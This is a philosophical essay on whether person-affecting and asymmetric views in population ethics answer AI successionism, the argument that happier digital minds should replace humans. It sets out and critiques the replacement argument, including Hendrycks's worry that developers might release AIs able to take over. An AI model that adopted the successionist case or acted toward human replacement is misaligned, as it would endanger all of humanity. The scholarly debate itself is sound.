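# Person-affecting and asymmetric views in population ethics as an answer to AI successionism

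## How does concern for everyone's welfare lead to the conclusion that AI should replace humans?

AI successionism is the view that advanced AI or digital minds may, or should, succeed humanity, even if humans disappear. A digital mind is a computer system that has welfare, meaning its life can go well or badly for it. Whether any computer system has welfare, or ever will, is an open question. Some successionists value intelligence or complexity for its own sake and expect machines to have more of both. Others start from equal concern for every being that has welfare. Their argument draws on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist and how many there will be.

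Population ethicists disagree about whether adding a happy person to the world makes the world better. If it does, then adding a great many very happy machines might make it better too, perhaps by more than humanity's disappearance would make it worse. People who hold person-affecting views deny that adding a happy person makes the world better. They think what matters is how outcomes affect particular individuals, so, other things equal, we are permitted but not required to create beings with good lives.

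### A duty to step aside, or only permission

Successionism has a strong form, that AI should replace humans, and a weak form, that it would be acceptable if AI did. The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, defends something close to the strong form. He thinks that once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. Humanity would end through generational replacement, or through each generation being much smaller than the last, and the final humans would live alongside their artificial progeny. He says replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do, but he does not claim that it would be wrong to decline, and he would not bar anyone from having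 children.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, is nearer the weak form. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument that succession to AI, or to humans augmented with it, is inevitable. He claimed that nobody governs on behalf of humanity as a whole, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. These are predictions, so one could accept them all and still be appalled by the outcome. Sutton then encourages people to take pride in a great transition from things that replicate to things that are designed, but he hardly appeals to welfare. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* that he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they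 were conscious, were clearly distinct individuals, and had something like art and curiosity.

Successionism is often confused with "handover", in which humans survive but AI decides where civilisation goes. The writer Ruxandra Teslo distinguishes the two in *Handing over humanity* (2026). She found the handover idea alarmingly common in San Francisco. She found successionism neither popular nor common, though she had overheard people say it would be fine for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them.

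### Who defends it and who objects

An uncommon view can still matter if influential people hold it. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, argued at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats the story from a book by MIT professor Max Tegmark. Musk first took an interest in AI to fight Page's successionism, according to Teslo, but now seems to have accepted the idea. In September 2025 the AI market researcher Dan Faggella organised an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor" to humanity. When a speaker there suggested that AI could just be a tool for us, Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed (Samuel 2026, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*).

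In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks attacked the welfare-based version of successionism. He separates accelerationists, who want to maximise intelligence, complexity and energy use, from utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, and he considers the utilitarians more dangerous because their reasoning looks like kindness. He worries that utilitarians at AI companies might gamble with human survival, though he does not accuse them of wanting everyone dead. If the public voted to keep humans in control, some developers might think this would deprive future AIs of an enormous amount of well-being, and release AIs able to take over despite the risk of extinction.

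He is more alarmed than his evidence for how many people think this way warrants. Some of it consists of friendships, marriages and old house-shares that link AI company staff to effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible with one's money and career. The numbers come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that roughly one in ten AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be morally superior to us, and about another one in twenty because AI will be fitter to survive. These are one man's estimates, and I would conclude from them only that the view exists inside the industry.

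In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026), Émile Torres argues that the term "successionism" hides how many people favour some kind of replacement. Journalists use it to mean wholly new machines displacing us. Torres points out that many people in Silicon Valley reject that but hope for posthumans who are transformed versions of ourselves, created through brain uploading or radical enhancement. Some of them expect ordinary humans to live alongside the posthumans, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres finds this totally implausible, since beings that ran the world would have little reason to keep a useless species that uses up resources.

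The point about vocabulary seems right to me. The step from "wants enhancement" to "favours extinction" is much shakier, because it depends on Torres's forecast that coexistence would fail, which someone who wants coexistence may reject. If total well-being is the measure, though, it makes no difference to the welfare argument whether the happy digital minds descend from us or are built from scratch.

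### The argument in four premises

Here is the replacement argument, the case from impartial concern for welfare to the conclusion that humans should give way to happier artificial minds.

1. A being's welfare counts equally, whatever material its mind runs on.
2. Digital minds could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources.
3. If a being would have a good life, that is itself a reason to create it (the creation premise).
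4. This reason can outweigh the costs to existing humans.

Premise 1 has the widest appeal. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) proposes a principle of substrate non-discrimination, which holds that two minds that work the same way and have the same experiences have equal moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. The principle does not imply that any computer has experiences, so someone who doubts that machines can be conscious can accept it without worry. Shiller thinks this doubt is a risky basis for opposing the argument, because a better understanding of minds could remove it without settling the moral question.

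One can also reject premise 1 outright and claim a special loyalty to one's own kind. Hendrycks does roughly this with Eigenism, a theory on which each person's concern for others varies with how closely connected they are to that person. Shulman and Bostrom note that states already show this kind of partiality by spending more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. They also warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals, and that digital minds working as our advisers and assistants might be closer to us than strangers in distant countries.

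The idea behind Premise 2 goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains enormously more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. Nozick meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require sacrificing us all to the monster. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might one day build such beings. They prefer the less pejorative term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and they list nine ways one could come about.

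The simplest way for digital minds to surpass humans in total welfare is copying. Software can be copied as fast as hardware allows, so population growth that would take humans several centuries could take digital minds a fraction of one human lifetime. With enough of them, no single digital mind would have to be happier than a human. The philosopher Derek Parfit observed that a very large population is easier to imagine than a life millions of times better than the best human life.

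A digital mind also takes fewer resources to sustain than a human, since it needs no food or housing and does not fall ill. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which would be 120 times as much life for the same energy.

Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human and live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. The extra speed requires extra hardware, but it gives a digital mind a way to turn more wealth into more experience per year, which a human mostly cannot do. Not everyone accepts that these extra subjective years would add well-being, but the overall argument does not depend on them.

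The most speculative of the four is hedonic range, the possibility of pleasures beyond anything a human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom support it by arguing that there was more selection pressure for intense pain than for intense pleasure, because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few seconds in a fire, but no single meal or mating adds nearly as many. An engineer designing a mind would not have to copy this imbalance.

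Any one of these paths would be enough to support premise 2, so doubts about particular paths weaken it only somewhat. But doubt about whether computers can have welfare at all would undermine every path.

Premise 3 looks the least controversial of the four, and Shiller's version of the argument needs only a weaker claim. His Future Beneficence Principle is that if we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations by giving up comparatively little ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those generations are. He argues from a judgment most people accept, that it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for our own economic gain, even though many of the people who will suffer for it would never have existed had we behaved differently. If their lives are still worth living, we have not made them worse off, yet we think we acted badly.

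Shiller argues that we already care about how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be, and that it is hard to see why this concern should give us reason not to lower future well-being but no reason to raise it. He adds that almost every large policy does both good and harm in the far future, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything.

Instead of the creation premise, Shiller needs only the claim that, when we choose which beings will come next, we should choose the better off. Someone could accept this claim while thinking that happy lives give us no reason to have a next generation at all. So refuting premise 3 does not automatically answer Shiller.

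Premise 4 can be true for two reasons. Shiller keeps the harm to humans small by proposing that extinction be gradual and voluntary, and he allows that we might keep a token number of humans in small communities for diversity. A strict utilitarian can instead argue that a large enough gain in welfare outweighs any loss to eight billion people. Shulman and Bostrom recognize this implication but do not recommend acting on it. They prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. This would sacrifice almost none of the welfare a utilitarian wants, and humans might do at least 90% as well as if they had everything, because total resources would be so much larger than today's economy.

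Hendrycks is not persuaded by this offer of what he calls a terrarium. He argues that nobody can control the outcome so precisely, and that utilitarians who had to choose would almost certainly choose the AIs. The compromise does make extinction avoidable in practice, but it leaves the argument unchanged, since anyone who simply adds up welfare must regard that last 0.01% as a small waste.

### Swapping humans out one at a time

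In *Group prioritarianism*, Frank Hong (2024) shows that the problem extends well beyond utilitarianism to other theories of welfare. He assumes that the resources that sustain one happy human could sustain ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's well-being. In his example, all the universe's resources support 100 happy humans, a number he acknowledges is too low. Replacing one human with ten super-beneficiaries, and repeating this until no humans remain, produces a world of 1,000 super-beneficiaries. If each swap makes the world better, and "better than" is transitive, the world with no humans is the best in the sequence.

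We can see why so many theories approve of every swap by checking four standard views in a case where each human has a welfare of 1 and each super-beneficiary has a welfare of 100.

- On the total view, one population is better than another if its sum of welfare is greater.
- On the average view, the population with the higher welfare per head is better.
- On the prioritarian view, we add up welfare but give less weight to each extra unit the better off someone already is, for instance by adding up square roots.
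- On the critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some positive threshold, so we subtract the threshold from each life before adding. The table uses a threshold of 0.5.

| View | 100 humans | 99 humans, 10 super-beneficiaries | 1,000 super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 1,099 | 100,000 |
| Average | 1 | about 10.1 | 100 |
| Prioritarian (square root) | 100 | 199 | 10,000 |
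| Critical-level (threshold 0.5) | 50 | 1,044.5 | 99,500 |

The values in every row rise at each step. Under the prioritarian discount, 100 times the welfare counts for only 10 times as much, but replacing one human who counts for 1 with ten new beings who count for 10 each still raises the total from 1 to 100. Hong considers an even harsher discount, on which welfare above the best human level counts for nothing. If the happy humans in the example are already at that level, each super-beneficiary counts exactly as much as a human, and replacing one human with ten super-beneficiaries still multiplies the total by ten.

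Raising the threshold on the critical-level view does not help humanity either. With a threshold of *c*, each swap changes the score by 10(100 − *c*) − (1 − *c*) = 999 − 9*c*, which is positive whenever *c* is below 111. A threshold above 111 would stop the swaps, but every human life would then score below −110, and the best population would be an empty one.

Hong's sequence only ranks outcomes. To conclude that we should bring about the best one, he assumes consequentialism, the view that the right act depends only on how good its consequences are. Someone who believes in rights could agree that the last world in the sequence is the best and still refuse to displace anyone to bring it about. One could also value things other than welfare, such as humanity's survival. Hong finds neither position obviously false, but he wants people who care only about welfare to be able to side with humanity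 too, so he develops a theory that gives priority to worse-off groups.

Among the existing theories he surveys, only strong person-affecting views reject the swaps. On these views, one world can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Suppose a swap replaces one human's good life with ten excellent lives. The four views in the table all treat those ten lives as a gain, though the average view does so only because they are so far above the average. But the swap is not better for the ten, because without it they would not have existed and so would not have been worse off. If morality is about making people happy and not about making happy people, as the philosopher Jan Narveson put it in 1973, then their happiness was never a reason to create them, and premise 3 is false.

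## What do person-affecting and asymmetric views say about creating new beings, and why?

The claim that a being's happiness is no reason to create it began as a defence of utilitarianism. Critics had argued that utilitarians must want people to have as many children as possible, so long as each child's happiness would exceed its misery. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, replied that the critics had misunderstood the theory. Utilitarians want everyone to be as happy as possible, which in logical form means that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. We can comply with this fully without creating anyone.

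Narveson explained the critics' mistake with a story about a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the happiness of the Fervians is about to rise greatly because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the country. The average does go up, but none of the people listening becomes any happier, because the king has only changed who counts as a Fervian. Narveson thought parents make the same mistake if they expect to raise the general happiness just by having a happy baby. The baby's arrival may please or burden other people, and those effects count. Apart from them, nobody is happier than before, including the baby, who didn't exist before.

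The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of one million equally happy beings, though he admitted that he would not know how to argue with someone who did not. Narveson answered that there is nothing to argue about, because the size of a population is a matter of taste. He pointed out that we have a duty to keep our promises, but nobody concludes that we should make as many promises as possible. He accepted that this view applies to our own species, so a universe with people in it is not, as such, morally better than one without any.

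He did think we have a duty not to have a child who would be miserable. We meet the duty to relieve suffering if we relieve the sufferer or if nobody suffers in the first place, and we breach it only if someone actually suffers. So a couple who decline to have a happy child neglect nobody, while a couple who knowingly have a miserable child breach the duty because they have created someone who suffers.

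Narveson's 1973 slogan, quoted in Broome (2005), is that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people." John Broome named the idea behind it the "intuition of neutrality": adding a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. He considers it our most common intuition and shares it, but he spent almost fifteen years arguing against it, as Frick (2014) notes in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*. One of Broome's examples, which Frick also quotes, is road safety. When we calculate the value of safer roads, we count the people whose lives we save but routinely ignore the well-being of all their descendants, although it would usually come to far more.

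### No duty, no reason, no improvement

People who repeat Narveson's slogan may have any of three claims in mind.

- No duty: we do nothing wrong if we decline to create someone who would have a good life.
- No reason: the fact that she would have a good life does not count in favour of creating her at all.
- No improvement: the world would not be better for containing her.

The no-duty claim is the easiest to accept, but it barely weakens the replacement argument. Many people think it would be better if they gave more to charity, yet also think they do nothing wrong by keeping the money. Someone could likewise hold that we have a real reason to create happy lives but may decline to act on it. That person still accepts the creation premise. Rejecting the premise requires the no-reason claim. A consequentialist can infer that claim from the no-improvement claim, since consequentialists hold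 that all reasons to act come from making the world better.

Broome shows how one might argue from the weakest claim to the strongest. Suppose a couple could have a child who would almost certainly have a good life and whose existence would harm nobody else, but they choose not to. Most of us think they have done nothing wrong. But if adding a person were valuable in itself, their choice would have made the world worse than it could have been, and that is surely wrong if other things are equal. So adding a person is not valuable in itself.

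The weak step in the argument is "surely wrong". Raising a child takes years of effort, so other things are never equal in real cases, and this may partly explain our tolerance of childless couples. Anyone who thinks we may sometimes pass up a chance to improve the world can also accept the couple's choice while agreeing that the child would have improved it. The intuition about the couple therefore firmly supports the claim that they have no duty to have the child, but it needs further argument to support the claim that the child would not improve the world.

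Neutrality has a limit. Broome changes the case so that a genetic defect would give any child of the couple a short and bad life, and nobody is neutral about creating that child. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, gave the name "the Asymmetry" to the combined view that we ought not to create bad lives but are not required to create good ones. Philosophers now usually call it the procreation asymmetry. Johann Frick, whose 2014 Harvard dissertation is among the fullest defences of it, uses a stronger version, on which a life's being bad is a strong reason not to create it, but its being good is no reason to create it.

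Frick also mentions two softened versions. In the first, we have reasons to create good lives, but they are much weaker than our reasons to help people who already exist. In the second, we are neutral about creating lives only up to some level of well-being, and above that level a life's goodness is a reason to create it. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries, with pleasures beyond the human range, might well exceed that level, so the second version may not escape worries about overpopulation.

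Frick thinks the asymmetry cannot be explained by saying that harming people is generally worse than failing to benefit them, because we have weighty reasons to benefit people who already exist. If benefits simply mattered less than harms, our reasons to make existing people happy would be as weak as our reasons to create happy people. He sets two challenges for any better explanation. If we have reason to do what is good for existing people, why not also for people we could create? And if a bad life is a reason against creating someone, why is a good life not a reason in favour?

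### Whose interests count?

One way to meet these challenges is to limit whose well-being gives us reasons. There are three well-known ways to set this limit.

On presentism, only people who exist at the time of the choice count. David Heyd has defended something like this. Because future children don't count, the view rightly implies that we have no reason, for their sake, to create happy ones, but wrongly implies that we have no reason, for their sake, to avoid creating miserable ones. It also ignores future people whom we are certain to affect. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. It seems absurd to say the wound doesn't matter because the child didn't exist when we dropped the glass.

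Necessitarianism deals better with the case of the glass in the wood. On this view, only necessary people count, those who exist whichever option we choose. The injured child would have existed anyway, so her injury counts. But a miserable child whom we could choose not to conceive is contingent, since she exists only under some options, and her misery doesn't count. The philosopher Ben Bradley describes, without endorsing, an asymmetrical version that fixes this by counting all negative welfare but only the positive welfare of necessary people. This version yields both halves of the asymmetry, but only by stipulating them, so it doesn't explain why good and bad lives should count differently.

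Actualism derives both halves of the asymmetry from a single rule, that the people who count are those who ever actually live, given what we do. If we create a miserable child, she is an actual person, and we have done something bad for her. If we don't create a happy child, there is no actual person for whom that was bad.

Actualism runs into trouble because who is actual depends on what we choose. Frick imagines that we must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. Most people would choose J as the lesser evil. On actualism, if we create J, only J's interests count, so we should have created K, since that would not have been bad for J. By the same reasoning, if we create K, we should have created J. Actualism also can't guide us in advance, because we would need to know what we are going to do before we could work out what we ought to do.

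*The Morality of Causing People to Exist* describes a related circle, which arises if a possible person's interests start to count once we decide to create her. A man whose future child would have a bad life is permitted to decide to create her, because her interests don't yet count. Once he decides, they do count, so he ought to change his mind. If he does, they stop counting and he is again permitted to create her, and so on forever.

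### Lives that are worse for nobody

All three ways of drawing the line also face the non-identity problem, which Parfit popularized and which underlies Shiller's example of global warming. Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later, that child would not have been you. Large policies change whom people meet, whom they marry and when they conceive. Parfit asks how many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. He thinks that after a century or two, a major policy might leave nobody alive who would have existed without it.

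Suppose a community must choose whether to deplete or conserve certain resources. If it depletes them, the quality of life will be slightly higher for two centuries and then much lower for many centuries, although people's lives will still be worth living. The community clearly seems to have a strong reason to conserve. But the people in the poorer centuries would never have existed if the community had conserved, and their lives are worth living, so depletion is not worse for anyone who ever lives.

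Some philosophers conclude that there is no objection to Depletion. Thomas Schwartz argued in 1978 that we have no obligation to avoid lowering the quality of life in the further future. McMahan was unconvinced, and likened this to embracing the absurd conclusion to which an opponent has reduced your position. Parfit thought it made no moral difference that the bad effects were worse for nobody. Others hold that it makes some difference, so we have a reason to conserve, but a weaker one than if the same people would exist either way.

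*Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit 2017) illustrates the problem with two cases. Any child Sarah has will carry a disease that kills at forty, with no earlier symptoms. Clare will have such a child if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child who lives to eighty. Most of us think that Sarah may have her child and that Clare ought to wait. Yet if Clare goes ahead, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. So whatever is wrong with Clare's choice must involve the other child she could have had, not what she does to the child she has.

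Person-affecting views differ on whether we have a reason to create a better-off person instead of a different, worse-off person whose life would still be good. On a narrow view, we don't, so Clare need not wait and the community may deplete its resources. On a wide view, we do, so Clare has a reason to wait and the community has a reason to conserve, even though nobody would be worse off if they didn't. The wide verdict is much easier to believe, and Shiller relies on it.

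It is difficult to justify wide views without giving up neutrality. Parfit proposes that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even if the two outcomes benefit different people, and he counts being created with a good life as a benefit. This explains why Clare should wait. But it also counts against having no children at all, since the people we could have had would have benefited too, and Parfit was happy to accept that conclusion.

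In a later essay, Narveson kept neutrality, leaving it up to parents whether to have a child, but added the proviso that if they can choose which child to have, they should have the happier one. McMahan objected that nothing else in Narveson's theory supports the proviso, because nobody is worse off if the parents ignore it.

### Adam, Eve, Cain and Abel

*The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) contains small test cases that show how much the procreation asymmetry leaves undecided. In these cases, Adam stands for the present generation, and Eve, Cain and Abel are possible future people. Positive numbers represent good lives and negative numbers represent bad ones.

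In mixed addition, Adam has a welfare level of 10 whatever we do. We can leave him alone in the world, or add Eve and Cain with good lives and Abel with a slightly bad one, at −1. In costly addition, all three newcomers would have good lives, but Adam would drop from 10 to 9. In replacement, three people will join Adam in any case. We can create Eve, Cain and Abel with slightly good lives, or three different people with better lives, which would make Adam somewhat worse off. Thomas then considers a version of replacement in which Eve, Cain and Abel would have slightly bad lives.

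Hard views forbid costly addition, which means creating good lives in a way that makes people who exist independently of the choice worse off, while soft views permit it. Narrow and wide views differ on replacement. A hard view can be narrow or wide, and so can a soft view, so a theory's verdict on one case often doesn't determine its verdict on another.

| Case | On a hard view | On a soft view | On a narrow view | On a wide view |
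|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed addition (two good lives, one at −1, no cost to Adam) | Could go either way | We may add them or not | Open | Open |
| Costly addition (three good lives, Adam falls from 10 to 9) | We must not add them | We may add them or not | Open | Open |
| Replacement of slightly good lives by better ones, at a cost to Adam | Open | Open | We should keep the worse-off three | We should choose the better-off three |
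| Replacement of slightly bad lives by good ones, at a cost to Adam | Choose the good lives | Choose the good lives | Choose the good lives | Choose the good lives |

The entries for narrow views assume that nothing offsets Adam's loss. On a view that is both narrow and soft, the better lives might offset it, making the replacement permissible but not required. Thomas expects all kinds of views to agree on the bottom row, because Eve, Cain and Abel would each have a complaint about being given a bad life, and their three complaints could easily outweigh Adam's. A big enough loss to Adam could presumably reverse the verdict.

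Thomas thinks that a view that is both hard and wide is probably the most popular, and he develops it into a full rule for choices between two options, including risky ones. His version permits mixed addition. The top-left entry is open because a hard view rules out losses to people who exist anyway, and Abel is not one of them. His suffering must still count for something, but we can't tell from the cases how much unless we know why bad lives count and good ones don't.

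### Nobody complains about not existing

The usual explanation is that a wrong needs a victim. If we create Abel with a bad life, he can object to what we did, but if we don't create Eve, who would have been happy, she never exists to object.

Narveson seems to have relied on this thought, but he stated it in a way that doesn't work. He wrote that duties must always be duties to someone. As McMahan noticed, that would rule out any duty not to have a miserable child, because if we comply, there is nobody to whom we owed it. Narveson needed the principle that if we breach a duty, we must thereby wrong someone. This covers the miserable child, who exists if and only if we do the wrong thing.

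So complaints do explain why bad lives count against creation, provided that a life can be bad for someone even though never existing would not have been better for her. Parfit defends this proviso with the example of Sam, who will either suffer for fifty years or never exist. Fifty years of suffering is bad in itself and bad for Sam. We can say this without claiming that he would have been better off not existing, which sounds as though he would have been there to enjoy his non-existence.

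Parfit then uses the same point against the asymmetry. If a miserable life can be bad for someone without being worse than an alternative, a happy life can be good for someone in the same way. He considers it implausible to treat harms as bad in themselves and benefits as good only by comparison. Nebel, in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, still argues for a difference of this kind. He claims that it could be worse for a person to exist with a miserable life than not to exist, but not better for her to exist with a happy one. He models this on a similar asymmetry in the badness of early death.

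A defender of the complaint explanation doesn't have to follow Nebel. She can grant that being created is good for Eve and still say that Eve can't complain if we don't create her. Parfit replies that if we do create Eve, there will be an actual person with reason to be grateful, and he asks why only complaints should count. He allows that it may be more important to avoid giving people grounds for regret than to give them grounds for gratitude, but thinks this can only be a difference of degree. Pummer notes the same worry in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, that the person-affecting view itself appeals to an asymmetry between complaints and gratitude. If so, the complaint explanation replaces one unexplained asymmetry with another. I think it still has some value, since the idea that wrongs need victims is appealing outside population ethics, but someone who starts out thinking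 that happy lives matter has little reason to be persuaded by it.

The complaint explanation also gives awkward answers in Thomas's cases. In mixed addition, Abel has a complaint if we create him and nobody has a complaint if we don't, so the explanation implies that we should leave Adam as the only person. The same reasoning applies with a thousand Eves and one Abel. Since any large future will contain some bad lives, the present generation apparently ought to prevent any future, which Thomas does not find compelling. In replacement, only Adam can complain, so the explanation leads to the narrow verdict. Clare's child can't complain either.

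### Well-being matters because people matter

Frick thinks that most theories of population go wrong by treating well-being as something to promote, so that the more of it there is, the better. On that view, there is no deep difference between raising the well-being of someone who exists and creating someone new who will have some. Presentists, necessitarians and actualists accept the view and disagree about whose well-being to promote, whereas Frick wants to replace it. He observes that we care about other values, such as justice and freedom, without thinking that we should create more people so that they can be just to each other or free.

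He uses the making of promises as his model. If you are deciding whether to promise a neighbour that you will walk her dog tomorrow, knowing that you won't be able to is a reason not to promise, but knowing that you will is no reason to promise. The neighbour has a claim on you only if you make the promise, so without it you have nothing to live up to. Prudential reasons can work the same way. Not having a working oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Everest, but having one is no reason to climb it.

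Frick thinks that well-being is like this too. If we create someone, we are held to the standard that her life be worth living. If we don't create her, the standard doesn't apply. He puts this as a conditional requirement: we have a reason to see to it that, if we create a new person, her life is at least worth living.

Frick's reason covers the whole conditional, so, as with Narveson's duty to relieve suffering, we can comply either by giving the person a decent life or by not creating her. If her life would be irredeemably miserable, only the second option remains, so we have a reason not to create her. If we acquired a reason to make her life go well only *once* we had created her, then beforehand nothing would count against creating a miserable person, and afterwards we could do nothing for her. Frick's account therefore explains why bad lives count against creation even before any victim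 exists, which actualism could not do.

The account is most open to objection in its treatment of happy lives. Frick concedes that his notion of a standard is already asymmetric, since failing a standard counts against an option but meeting it doesn't count in favour. Resting the case on standards alone would therefore beg the question, so he gives a separate argument. He argues that well-being matters only because people matter, and that a person matters because of properties she has, such as having a good of her own and being capable of choosing her ends. Someone who never exists has no properties. So if we don't create a person who would have been happy, her missing happiness is no cause for moral concern, and we therefore had no reason to create her.

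One can accept nearly all of this and reject the last step. Even if nothing is regrettable about a world in which Eve never exists, her happiness in a world where she does exist might still be worth having for her sake, and this might have been a reason to bring that world about. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick conflates the idea that we should help people for their own sakes with the idea that we have reasons to help them only if they exist. Aaron (2022) makes a similar objection and also argues that promising and Frick's other analogies don't support his view.

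Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider Frick's account more plausible than its predecessors, but they criticise the conditional requirement and the rules he uses to draw conclusions from it. It seems to me that they are criticising the right part of the account. Frick explains well how someone could care about people's well-being without wanting more people, but it is much less clear whether he has shown that everyone who cares about people's well-being should have this attitude.

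Still, Frick can say that Clare should wait, which is an advantage over the complaint explanation. He adds a Selection Requirement, on which, if we are going to create one of two possible people, we have a reason to create the happier one rather than the other. This is a reason to choose between them and needn't be a reason to create either. Frick compares it to choosing an oxygen mask for Everest, either the kind available to Edmund Hillary in 1953 or a modern one. If you are going up, you have a reason to take the modern one, but it doesn't follow that you have a reason to go up.

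Frick's justification is that once a person exists, we have reason to want her life to go as well as possible in absolute terms, even if it could not have gone better for her. If Clare's child dies at forty, we can regret this for the child's own sake, even though that child could not have lived longer. By having the child who lives to eighty instead, Clare brings the world closer to how she would have reason to want it. Frick can therefore hold a wide view without accepting a reason to add happy people. Like Shiller, he thinks we should prefer the better off when we choose who comes next, but he applies this preference only between options in which we create somebody.

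### Reasons that only justify

Thomas borrows a different idea from the philosopher Joshua Gert, who distinguishes reasons that require us to do something from reasons that merely justify doing it. For example, the enjoyment you would get from a risky sport may justify the danger to yourself, but you do nothing wrong by staying at home. On this view, Eve's and Cain's good lives can justify creating them but never require it.

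This helps considerably with mixed addition. Abel's bad life gives us a requiring reason not to add the three, but the good lives of Eve and Cain can justify adding them anyway, so we don't have to prevent every future that contains a bad life. It may also help with costly addition. Thomas suggests that if good lives can justify creating someone who will suffer, perhaps they can also justify lowering Adam's welfare from 10 to 9, a position called the soft view.

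Gert's distinction is an incomplete explanation of the asymmetry. It lets us say that we have a requiring reason not to create bad lives and a justifying reason to create good ones, but it doesn't explain why the reasons differ in this way. Something else, such as Abel's complaint or Frick's conditional requirement, has to supply the requiring reason against bad lives. Combining Gert's distinction with complaints would remove the most embarrassing consequence of the complaint explanation, because Abel's complaint would no longer automatically override everybody else's good life.

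However, Gert's distinction undermines the no-reason claim. If good lives can justify what would otherwise be wrong, then the fact that a being would have a good life is a reason to create it, though not one that can oblige us. We would then have a reason to create a happy digital mind, and that reason would be strong enough to excuse some loss to people who already exist. How much loss depends on the weight we give to justifying reasons, and the distinction places no limit on that weight. Adam's fall from 10 to 9 is a modest sacrifice, but someone could use the same reason to excuse a fall to 5, or to zero.

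## Do these views block the case for replacing humans with happier digital minds?

Shulman and Bostrom note that if we have no reason to create new people, we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, however happy they would be. Their stronger objection to replacement is that if our duties are only to existing people, and creating super-beneficiaries would harm those people, we have a duty not to create them.

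The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in 2010 that humans have reason to oppose the creation of "posthumans" with greater moral status, power or potential for well-being. Once such beings existed, they would have the dominant claim to scarce resources, and we might have to hand over everything. On a person-affecting view, this can be a good reason not to create them, because the losses would fall on existing people and the gains would go to beings we had no reason to create. The total view rules this reason out, since posthumans would gain more than we lost.

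Because of the non-identity problem, the person-affecting principle protects fewer humans than it seems to. If super-beneficiaries took resources from the humans alive two centuries from now, those humans would not have existed without the decision to create the super-beneficiaries. As long as their lives were still worth living, the decision would not be worse for any of them. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think the principle gives us no duty to avoid creating super-beneficiaries who would harm only later generations, though it gives us no duty to create them either.

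A strict person-affecting principle also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and perhaps a reason not to if doing so would make present people worse off. Shulman and Bostrom expect most people to reject the strict principle for this reason and to prefer something weaker, such as giving existing people's interests extra but not absolute weight. The versions that most people could accept may therefore not protect humanity from replacement.

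### Better in one respect, or better overall

Hong tests person-affecting views by asking whether they reject each step in his sequence of one-for-ten swaps. On what he calls a strong view, one world is better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for somebody. On a weak view, that restriction applies to only one important dimension of value, so a world that is better for nobody can still be better overall because of another, such as total or average welfare.

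Weak views appeal to people because of cases like Parfit's Depletion, which Hong illustrates with numbers. If we conserve the environment, present and future people both have a welfare of 100. If we exploit it, present people have 110, but a different set of future people have only 50. Exploiting it is worse for nobody, so we can't condemn it on a strong view, but we can on a weak view because total and average welfare are both lower.

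But replacing one human with ten super-beneficiaries also raises the total and the average, and by far more than in the environmental case. If these gains can outweigh a loss of 10 to present people there, it is hard to see why they should not count here. A weak view implies at most that each replacement fails to improve the world in one respect, so each could still make the world better overall.

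Strong views do block the sequence, but they have a drawback, which Hong illustrates with an argument about a super-beneficiary called Super Siri. X1 is the original population of humans, and X2 is the population after one replacement. A defender of a strong view would probably like to call X1 and X2 equally good, which sounds neutral, but there is an argument against this.

1. Super Siri exists in X2 but not in X1. Imagine X2+, which is just like X2 except that Super Siri has 100 times more well-being.
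2. X2+ is better than X2, since it is better for Super Siri and worse for nobody.
3. If X2 were exactly as good as X1, X2+ would have to be better than X1 as well.
4. But X2+ is better than X1 for nobody. Super Siri doesn't exist in X1, so she isn't better off than she would have been there, and everybody else is as before. On a strong view, then, X2+ is not better than X1.

So X1 and X2 can't be equally good, and since neither is better than the other, they must be incomparable. Step 4 assumes that existing can't be better for someone than never existing. Anyone who rejects this assumption can say the replacements are better for the super-beneficiaries.

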